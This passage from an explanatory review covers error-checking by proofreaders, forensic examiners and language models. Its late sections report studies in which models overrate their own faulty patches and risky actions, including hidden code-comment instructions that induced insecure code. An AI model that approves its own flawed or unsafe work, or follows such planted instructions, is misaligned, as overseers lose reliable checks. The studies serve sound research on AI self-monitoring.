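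Forgetting could also do some harm, because authors who no longer remember what they meant to write lose their advantage in spotting a plausible but wrong word. A delay would therefore help most with errors that any attentive reader could see, such as a missing "the", while an early check may be better for errors that only the author could recognize. Writers who have time for two readings could do one while they still remember what they meant and the other after a break.

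### Why proofreaders misjudge what helps

Cushing and Bodner's participants failed to notice what had helped them, and people in other studies made similar misjudgments. Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition and proofreading*, asked people to estimate their own accuracy. Vitello reports that in a follow-up comparison, participants missed more errors on screen than on paper but thought they had done equally well. In a series of IBM experiments in the 1980s, participants preferred paper even though their results were mostly no better on it. The German speakers who found more errors in dark text on a light background did not think it was more readable.

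This is probably because proofreaders see the errors they catch and not the ones they miss. Finding three mistakes while reading backward feels like success whether the page had three mistakes or ten. Advice based on experience can still be right, and Nebel had recommended for years that students read their work aloud before there was evidence for it. An author who wants to know whether a technique works for them would learn more by asking a colleague to plant a known number of errors in two similar passages, then checking one with the technique and the other without it.

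### Matching the technique to the error

The table gives the most likely use of each technique. There is direct evidence that reading aloud helps people find errors of grammar and word choice. Most of the other uses are inferred from what each method leaves on the page.

| Technique | Errors it suits | Errors it is likely to miss | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word from the end | Misspellings that make non-words | Wrong, missing or swapped words, and all errors of meaning | High, because grammar no longer helps the reader along |
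| Sentence by sentence from the end | Grammar and wording within a sentence | Contradictions, gaps in the argument | One extra, fairly slow reading |
| Reading aloud | Grammar, wrong words | "Their" for "there", probably faulty reasoning | Somewhat more than silent reading |
| Listening to a computer voice | Missing and repeated words | Words that sound alike, errors in layout | The length of the recording, plus pauses for corrections |
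| New but readable typeface | Unknown | Unknown | Seconds to change, plus another reading |
| Printing | No particular type | No particular type | Printing, then copying the corrections back |
| Delay | Slips that memory of the wording conceals | Things the author wrongly believes | Little work, but days or weeks of waiting |

Cushing and Bodner's results favour reading aloud over a single silent reading, but reading aloud takes longer. Someone who reads 240 words a minute silently and 180 aloud needs 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word report silently and about 33 minutes to read it aloud. In the extra eight minutes, they could reread a third of the report silently. An author with a deadline therefore also needs to know whether reading aloud is better than reading silently and then rereading the most important pages.

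## Do people judge more strictly when the author or the expected answer is hidden?

Reading aloud can help people notice the words on a page, but an author who has reached a mistaken conclusion needs a reason to doubt it. Experiments on reasoning suggest that people judge their own arguments more strictly and more accurately when they believe the arguments came from someone who disagrees with them. Forensic scientists have instead tried hiding the expected answer from examiners. The evidence that case information can sway an examiner is stronger than the evidence that withholding it improves the examiner's work.

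### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to evaluate their own arguments without realizing it. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers. For example, if none of a shop's apples are organic, then some of its fruit is not organic, but this conclusion depends on the unstated premise that apples are fruit. Participants chose an answer to each problem and explained why.

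The researchers then presented the problems again, reminded participants of their answers, showed them an answer and explanation supposedly from another person, and let them change their minds. On one problem, the researchers secretly presented the participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's. The "reminder" for that problem showed the correct answer to people who had been wrong and the most common wrong answer to people who had been right.

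Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". When the researchers described the swap afterwards, 47% of participants said they hadn't noticed it. These people had rejected their own argument 56% of the time. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the rejection rate was 58%.

| Participants who missed the swap | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
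| Rejected their own argument for a correct answer | 41% | 43% |
| Had the correct answer before the swap | 41% | 43% |
| Had the correct answer after it | 62% | 64% |

The difference between the first two rows is evidence of better judgement: participants rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for correct ones, so more of them ended up with the correct answer. If they had only become harsher, they would have rejected both kinds equally often, and the overall rejection rate could still have been 56%.

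The participants were only somewhat better than chance at choosing which arguments to reject, though. In the first experiment, 59% of their arguments supported wrong answers, so random rejections would have been right 59% of the time, compared with 70% for the participants' rejections. They also rejected about two in five of their arguments for correct answers. An author who did the same while revising a sound report would do it a lot of harm.

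Seeing a problem a second time does not seem to explain the improvement. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change it. Among those who later missed the swap, 24% abandoned a correct answer at this stage and 20% abandoned a wrong one. Justifying their answers did not help them tell good ones from bad, but they got better at this when they read the same justifications as a stranger's.

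However, the swap changed more than the apparent author. Participants also believed they had given a different answer, so the argument seemed to oppose their own position. Trouche and colleagues expected this to matter. Earlier research on belief bias had found that when people agree with a conclusion, they accept most arguments for it and are worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. If disagreement is what makes people careful, removing the name from a draft will do little to help an author who still believes its conclusion. The swap also drew the attention of everyone who had been wrong to the correct answer, which may have helped them recognize it. To isolate the effect of authorship, an experimenter could present people's own arguments as a stranger's while correctly reminding them of the answers they gave.

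The results also leave out the participants who said they noticed the swap, about half of the total. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the problem correctly said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. A Discover article, also called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that the people who missed the swap may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Some of the excluded people probably missed it too, since only 32% of those who said they had noticed could identify the altered problem. Either way, the experiments provide little evidence about how careful reasoners treat their own work.

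Someone using a language model can simply relabel the model's text as another author's, but authors can't hide from themselves that they wrote a text. An author working alone can instead try assuming that their first answer was wrong.

### Assuming that the first answer was wrong

The average of several people's estimates is usually more accurate than a typical individual estimate, because some of their errors cancel out. Vul and Pashler (2008) found that averaging two guesses by the same person also helps, and helps more when time passes between the guesses. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether people could get a similar benefit without waiting.

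In one study, 101 students in Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then simply estimated the dates again. The others could see their first estimates and were told to assume that each was "off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and make a new estimate on that basis.

These second estimates were not reliably more accurate than the first. The benefit came from averaging the two, and a little algebra shows why a second guess can help without being better. Suppose the first guess is *e* years too late and the second is *d* years too late, with *d* negative if the second guess is too early. The average is then (*e* + *d*)/2 years too late, and it is closer to the truth than the first guess whenever

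−3*e* < *d* < *e*

Suppose an event happened in 1800 and someone first guesses 1830. Averaging that with a second guess gives a better estimate than the first guess alone if the second falls between 1710 and 1830. The second guess can be almost three times as far off as the first if it errs in the other direction, but it must be more accurate than the first if it errs in the same direction.

| What the researchers averaged with the first estimate | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Pairs of estimates on opposite sides of the true date |
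|---|---|---|
| The same person's second estimate, without special instructions | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's second estimate, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another participant's first estimate | 7.1 | 17.6% |

On these figures, arguing with oneself improved accuracy a little over half as much as asking someone else. The advantage of asking someone else is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 points in favour of arguing with oneself to 6.2 points in favour of asking someone else. Averaging made 72% of the students who had the special instructions more accurate and 24% less accurate.

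The two groups had different chances of winning a prize, which might have encouraged the group with the special instructions to guess more boldly the second time. Herzog and Hertwig therefore ran another group with that group's incentive but without its instructions. This group also estimated twice, and its gain was only 0.7 points.

*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* (White and Antonakis, 2013) raised a more serious objection to how Herzog and Hertwig measured the gain, which was by taking each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. A student who repeats 21 answers and improves on the other 19 has a median improvement of zero, however large those 19 improvements are. Students without special instructions were freer to repeat themselves, so this measure could hide their gains. White and Antonakis found that the difference between the groups disappeared under measures unrelated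 to how often people repeated an answer. They concluded that people don't need the special instructions to benefit from averaging.

In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list several other studies, including one by White and Antonakis, in which averaging one person's estimates increased accuracy. That basic finding therefore looks fairly secure, and the dispute is about whether telling people to assume they were wrong improves accuracy further. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) also suggest that a delay helps because people forget their first estimate and the knowledge they used to construct it, so the second depends less on the first. Waiting before proofreading is supposed to work in much the same way.

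Most checking doesn't produce estimates that can be averaged. An editor who first thinks an argument is valid, then assumes it is faulty and finds an apparent gap, has to decide which view is right. Herzog and Hertwig's results give no reason to trust the second opinion over the first. Telling an editor to assume there is a mistake may still be useful for generating objections, but the editor might well report a mistake that isn't there.

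### Fingerprint examiners and the expected answer

A checker who does not yet know the expected answer has less bias to resist. Most of the research on this comes from forensic science, where examiners compare marks from a crime scene with samples from a suspect and often know something about the case. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the investigation to an innocent American, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match.

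Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used that case to test five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year, without knowing when. A colleague then showed each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. It was actually a pair the same examiner had judged to be a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who didn't know about the study, had confirmed all five matches.

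The examiners had instructions to ignore the background and look only at the prints. One of the five called the pair a match again, three now said it was definitely not a match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Dror and colleagues did not retest anyone without the misleading story, so their experiment can't show how often examiners change their minds anyway. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) provide a baseline in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They retested 72 examiners after about seven months, under conditions designed to minimize bias, giving each examiner 25 pairs of prints they had seen before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (decisions that two prints came from different sources). Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive".

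If each of the five examiners in the Madrid experiment had a one-in-ten chance of changing a decision, four or more would do so in about one in 2,000 experiments. Even if the longer gap and more difficult prints raised that chance to three in ten, four or more would do so in only about 3% of experiments. The story about the FBI therefore probably influenced the examiners, although five people are too few to estimate usefully how common such influence is.

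The follow-up used more ordinary case information and gave a much less clear result. Charlton (2011), in *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science*, describes how he and Dror gave each of six examiners eight pairs of fingerprints from the examiner's own past cases. Four pairs came with no case information and four with a misleading detail, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

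| Original decision | Changed with misleading information | Changed with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Charlton attributes all four changes in the first column to the misleading information, but two decisions changed without any. If case information had no effect, a difference at least as large as four against two would arise by chance about two-thirds of the time. That calculation treats the 48 decisions as independent, which is generous because one examiner made three of the six changes. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) cites the 17% rate as an early demonstration of contextual bias, but that rate means little unless it is compared with the 8% of decisions that changed without misleading information.

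Courts worry most that an examiner who hears about a confession will match an innocent person's print. None of the 12 exclusions changed to an identification. All four changes were away from identification, as in the Madrid experiment, where the examiners were told about a notorious false match.

*Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) also analyses decisions by six examiners, apparently the same ones, so it may not be a separate replication. Support from other forensic fields is broader. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found that confirmation bias had an influence in 29 studies across 14 disciplines. In one DNA study, analysts formed different opinions of the same mixed sample if they knew that a suspect had accepted a plea bargain.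 The general claim that context can sway forensic experts is therefore much better supported than any particular figure for how often it does.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Laboratories can keep a confession from an examiner, but not the suspect's fingerprint, which the examiner has to compare with the mark from the crime scene. Seeing the suspect's print can bias that comparison. A smudge in the mark may look like a meaningful detail once the examiner has seen a similar detail in the print, and the examiner may then count the resemblance as evidence of a match. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found a related effect in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*. Examiners were more inclined to call a crime-scene mark suitable for comparison when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone.

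Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a remedy for DNA analysis, which was to examine the evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, developed it into linear sequential unmasking. Applied to a fingerprint, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. A case manager removes information that the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession.
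2. The examiner studies the crime-scene mark alone and records its features.
3. The examiner also records a level of confidence in this analysis, perhaps by marking features green, yellow or red.
4. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
5. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and has to document every change.

The limits are the main addition to the 2008 version, which let examiners make any change as long as they documented it. Dror, Thompson and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also base the limits on the examiner's recorded confidence. Examiners could then revise tentative judgements fairly freely, while the laboratory could forbid changes to confident ones or require a blind review by a colleague. If the first analysis contains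 many low-confidence judgements, several examiners could study the mark independently and agree on an interpretation before any of them sees the suspect's print.

Forbidding all changes would be simpler, but examiners sometimes notice a real oversight when they see the suspect's print. Documentation alone makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. The compromise depends on examiners rating their confidence honestly and reasonably accurately.

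A later version, linear sequential unmasking-expanded, covers other kinds of expert judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains that experts should examine the evidence itself first, then the other relevant information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A handwriting expert would study the disputed document before the suspect's writing, and a pathologist would examine the body before anything else. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) extends the advice to detectives, who should watch camera footage before they read eyewitness statements.

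The reasoning behind these procedures is plausible, but experiments showing that context can bias examiners don't measure how much a particular procedure helps. Around 2022, CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, reported that the developers of a worksheet for the expanded version were still looking for laboratories to test it. A proper trial would compare examiners who used the procedure with examiners who didn't, on prints whose source the researchers knew, and count both missed and false matches.

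### When context is evidence

In *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, the National Commission on Forensic Science took the view that examiners should rely solely on information relevant to their task, which broadly means what they need to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence itself. The surface on which police found a fingerprint is relevant because it can explain a distortion, but a confession is not, because it provides no information about the finger's ridges.

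Critics reply that context makes decisions more accurate, and in one sense they are right. People who confess are more likely to be guilty than people who don't, so an examiner who took confessions into account might name the right person more often. But the court will also hear about the confession, and may then count it twice.

Suppose that, before either piece of evidence, the odds that a suspect left the print are 1 to 100. The resemblance between the prints is 10 times as likely if the suspect left it as if someone else did, and the confession is 20 times as likely. If the two are independent, the combined odds are

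1/100 × 10 × 20 = 2

or 2 to 1. If the examiner has already let the confession influence the fingerprint report, the resemblance will seem 200 times as likely instead of 10. When the court adds the confession again, the odds become

1/100 × 200 × 20 = 40

or 40 to 1, although nobody has found any new evidence.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) summarizes a related argument by Thompson, which uses a model of the whole legal decision. Irrelevant information can lead an examiner to accept a match on weaker evidence, and a small drop in the evidence required can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

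These objections are weaker when one person both checks the evidence and makes the final decision, because that person can count each fact once. A pharmacist checking a dose should know the patient's weight, and an editor looking for contradictions needs the whole report. Even in the Madrid experiment, the examiners' doubts would have been sensible if the prints had really been a known false match, as their colleague said. Because the experiment measured only the harm done by false context, it can't show how much true context helps.

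Delaying context, as sequential unmasking does with the suspect's print, avoids some of this trade-off. Someone reviewing a clinical trial could study the results table first, write down a conclusion and a level of confidence, and only then read the report's conclusion. The reviewer would still see the whole report and could find contradictions between its parts. This works better for a second reader than for the author, who already knows the conclusion.

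## Do language models overlook errors in work they wrote or expected?

Language models often fail to correct an error in their own part of a conversation, even when they would correct the same error in a user's message. They also tend to rate code and actions too favourably just after producing them. There is much less evidence that these tendencies explain the mistakes models make in practice. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), three small models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own earlier mistakes when these were presented as a user's.

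At least three things could stop a model from correcting its own error, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Why the error remains | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational role | The error is in the model's own turn, and the model continues from it instead of questioning it | Moving the same text to a user's turn |
| Commitment | The model has already given this answer and favours it for that reason | Hiding the answer or attributing it to someone else |
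| Missing knowledge | The model can't tell that the answer is wrong | Outside evidence or a more capable checker |

The possible explanations for why a model overlooks an error are hard to tell apart in everyday use. When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, the mistake is in its own turn, its answer commits it to the mistake, and it may lack the correct information. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

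### The same error in two places

Tsui placed identical wrong answers either in the user's message, along with the question, or at the start of the model's own turn, as if the model had just generated them. In the second case, the model could continue from the answer. When a user's message asked for 1 + 1 and gave the answer 3, the model replied that this was wrong, but when the same answer was in its own turn, it stopped without correcting it.

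The main test covered 14 open-source models that answer without first working through a long chain of reasoning. It used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes, and 448 solutions to harder problems containing mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

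Accuracy here is the share of problems on which the model still reaches the correct final answer. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, got 99.7% of the trivial questions right when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. A blind spot of zero would mean the location of the error made no difference.

The 14 models averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

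| Problems | Error in model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when a model corrects few errors wherever they appear. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, solved 18.1% of the harder maths problems when the error was in the user's turn and 2.0% when it was in the model's own turn. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model failed to solve more than four-fifths of the problems even with the error in the user's turn.

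Missing knowledge can't explain the gap between the two placements, since the question and the error are the same in both. But the placement changes the task as well as the apparent author. A model has to reply to an answer proposed in a message it receives, but it may have nothing to add to an answer already in its own turn, which nobody has asked it to check. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and so describes the effect as one of conversational role, not authorship.

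*Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether AI agents working in a chain were worse at tracing a defect to their own company than to another one, and found that the apparent bias disappeared in comparisons of defects at the same distance. With six companies, agents based on a GPT model were right 6.1% of the time when the defect started in their own company and 37.2% when it started elsewhere. But accuracy also depended on where the defect entered the chain, ranging from 5.4% to 97.7% even when the whole chain belonged to one company.

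### Why "Wait" helps

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, and on the trivial questions it worked slightly better than moving the error to the user's turn. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors.

However, every answer in the benchmark was wrong. Half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model that responded to "Wait" by switching its answer would get them all right without thinking. The results also can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which self-correction sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. It also suggests that a fresh session would avoid the blind spot, though it did not measure this.

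Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example conversations that developers use to train a model to answer questions. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers, so few of them show an error being corrected. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "No", in several datasets. The median number per example was zero in each of four ordinary datasets, and 30 and 170 in two datasets that reasoning models had generated. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so their examples are probably much longer, and the counts may exaggerate the difference.

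Tsui found stronger evidence by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its average blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably not just learned more maths.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Error in model's turn, before and after training | Error in user's turn, before and after training |
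|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% |
| School maths | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% |
| Harder maths | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% |

Most of the change came from the model getting better at correcting errors in its own turn. But on two of the three sets, it also got worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, which makes the blind spot look smaller without any improvement in self-correction.

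Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui compared the activations for errors in the model's turn with those for the same errors in the user's turn, and averaged the differences to get a "conversational-role direction". Tsui then used this direction to shift the activations for an error in the model's turn towards the pattern for a user's turn, without changing the text. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%.

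This is good evidence that the model's internal representation of role affects whether it corrects an error. But this representation doesn't explain the whole gap, because a stronger shift raised accuracy only to 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error was really in the user's turn. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

### Reasoning models

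Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot in most of Tsui's tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, did slightly better on both sets of maths problems when the error was in its own turn. Exceptions included a smaller version of the same model, which had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

Other research suggests that reasoning models have learned to doubt their work before a problem is visible. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed check, from corrections that a model makes without one. Reasoning models consistently made corrections of the second kind, while ordinary models made few. An ordinary model may therefore keep building on a plausible mistake because nothing in the text prompts it to stop.

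A model can give the correct final answer without correcting its working. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in the reasoning of several models. On school maths problems, models in the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right answer but left the error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors in a similar test.

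Tsui's accuracy measure counts both kinds of recovery as success. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the answer, but a silent recovery is a missed error for anyone who plans to publish the working or rely on it as an explanation.

### Mistakes that models really make

As in the proofreading experiments, planted errors may be easier to correct than real ones. A model that would normally solve a problem can use the same knowledge to reject someone else's wrong solution. When the model makes the mistake itself, it may lack that knowledge.

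Tsui therefore collected mistakes that three small models had made in maths and factual questions and had not corrected. Each model then saw its own mistakes in a user's turn. The models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The counts are also small, as the lowest figure represents six mistakes out of 138. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the contrast with other errors, which also appeared in the user's turn.

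| Errors shown to Llama-3.1-8B | Share it corrected |
|---|---|
| Planted in trivial questions | 79.7% |
| Planted in school maths | 65.2% |
| Language models' mistakes in harder maths | 18.1% |
| Its own factual mistakes | 10.8% |
| Its own maths mistakes, first collection | 9.9% |
| Its own maths mistakes, second collection | 4.3% |

The problems differ in difficulty, which clearly affected the results, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who made the mistake. When Tsui left out two sets of very hard problems, the three models' results on the first maths collection rose from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

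Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that a model knew enough to catch, because a model that failed to correct a mistake in the user's turn might have corrected it with a better prompt. But the figures may overstate the benefit of moving the text. Tsui selected mistakes that the models had left uncorrected in their own turn, so the success rate there was zero by definition. Tsui did not test whether some models might have corrected a few of these mistakes on a second attempt in their own turn.

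Missing knowledge is therefore a plausible explanation for most of the remaining mistakes, but the experiment can't prove it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a related "error depth hypothesis", that stronger models make fewer simple mistakes, so the ones they do make tend to be deeper and harder for them to correct. In its tests, the weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger one. If this holds more widely, changing how a text is presented could expose a smaller share of a model's remaining errors as the model improves, even if it gets no worse at checking.

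### Rating finished work

Models often have to judge work without correcting it. A coding assistant may write a patch, a proposed change to a program, and then rate the patch before anyone uses it. Khullar and colleagues, who introduced the idea of self-attribution bias, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks like this. They used three prompt formats:

- **Baseline:** the patch is in a user's turn in a new conversation.
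- **Previous turn:** the patch is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.

The researchers ran the software tests that came with each programming problem to find out which patches worked. They then used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

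| Format, with the model rating its own code | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the bias was greatest where a good check mattered most. Adding a point to every rating would have left the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Missing knowledge isn't the cause, because at baseline, when the code was in the user's turn, the ratings separated good code from bad almost perfectly.

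In their text, Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater for these results. But in the figure caption, they write that GPT-5 rated its own code in the on-policy test and Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the off-policy comparison. Either way, the fall from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 comes from on-policy ratings. If the caption is right, though, the comparison with off-policy ratings, where AUROC stayed at 0.99, also involves a change of rater.

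Khullar and colleagues avoided that problem in a wider comparison, where each model rated its own code and code from each of the others. The bias was strongest when a model rated its own. Putting someone else's code in an assistant turn often had little effect, which differs from Tsui's result, where errors the model had not generated were enough to produce a blind spot. The bias therefore seems closer to commitment, or to a model recognizing its own work, than to a simple effect of the assistant role. Still, some off-policy tests involving risky computer actions also showed shifts, so authorship isn't always necessary.

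In one test, researchers hid instructions in a program's comments to induce models to write insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve the result. Self-attribution made approval five times as likely. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, but 0 when it had apparently just sent the email. Changes in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

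Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the security of code did not consistently reduce the bias. This doesn't contradict Tsui's results for reasoning models, because a model can learn to recover from bad steps partway through a maths problem without learning to rate its own finished work, such as a patch, fairly.

### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested commitment more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it change its answer in a second prompt. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced it in the other half. Some prompts also included advice attributed to another language model, whose accuracy was stated.

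The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by an average of 21 percentage points, although the prompt contained no new evidence. With the answer hidden and no advice, average confidence hardly changed.

To test whether copying the visible answer without rereading the question could explain this, the researchers asked the model to choose the even number from a pair and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't merely copying. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it could do perfectly, perhaps partly because of misleading advice.

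Another possibility is that a model gives more weight to anything written in the conversation than to facts it learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the evidence was in the conversation too. The effect persisted. The model changed 17.2% of answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden.

In another experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the effect disappeared. The answer apparently stayed in the same place in the conversation, which suggests that its supposed author mattered. But the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have weakened Gemma's trust in the answer.

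OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, behaved similarly in the main task, changing 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden. But Kumaran and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers, and a change isn't necessarily an improvement. Gemma's first answers were right about three-quarters of the time, so changing them at random would have made its results worse. Hiding an answer can remove a model's unjustified bias toward keeping it, but the model still needs a good reason to choose a different one.

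Models can also overreact to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy warranted. Supporting advice had roughly the right effect. A model may therefore change its answer when a user says it is wrong, whether or not there was an error, so a neutral request to check the answer is more informative.

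### Telling the model who wrote the work

A simpler remedy would be to leave the text in place and tell the model that someone else wrote it. The evidence on such labels is mixed. Khullar and colleagues put insecure patches in a user's turn and either told the model rating them that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on a 10-point scale.

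In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that labels did matter. They had ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The models then rated the sets on a 7-point scale for four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because all the ingredients came from the same list, a model couldn't recognize its own sets by their writing style.

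The researchers paired sets that a model had rated about equally when it didn't know who had chosen them, then described each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They avoided naming particular models because an earlier study had found that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

Models scored a set 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own selection than when it was labelled as another model's. Who had actually chosen the set made no significant difference. All ten models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. Six raised their scores for these sets and also lowered their scores for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for sets labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's.

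Part of the disagreement with Khullar and colleagues is about the size of the effect. On a 7-point scale, which spans six points, 0.43 points is about 7% of the range. Half a point on Khullar's scale is about 5%. Chae and colleagues also tested research proposals, and there the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 2% of the range. An effect that small would fall well within the variation that Khullar and colleagues considered minor.

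The tasks also differ in how much a judge has to go on besides the label. A set of story ingredients has no correct score, while an insecure patch contains a defect that the judge can point to. For the research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement, lowered them for feasibility, and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness.

The effect of a label may depend on whether it matches the structure of the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues said "you wrote this" about code in a user's turn, nothing else supported the claim. Kumaran's experiment did the reverse, telling a model that an answer it had just given came from elsewhere. Labeling a model's own work as someone else's may have a larger effect than labeling someone else's work as the model's. Researchers could test this by applying both kinds of label to the same patches, some in user turns and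 some in assistant turns, and comparing the ratings with the results of the software tests.

Some of the difference could also come from the models tested. Seven of Chae and colleagues' ten models date from April 2026, while Khullar and colleagues used models released up to August 2025. Neither result necessarily holds for models released since.

Asking a model to look for errors may matter more than telling it who wrote the text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports almost 10,000 reviews of scientific papers by two models. Changing the author labels on the papers had minimal effect on the scores. Both models found only a small fraction of 145 planted errors, but a one-sentence instruction to verify the work roughly doubled the number they found. The labels described human authors, not the reviewing model, so the study doesn't test self-attribution. The results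 suggest that a reviewer can be unbiased about the author and still miss most of the errors.

### Familiar images with something changed

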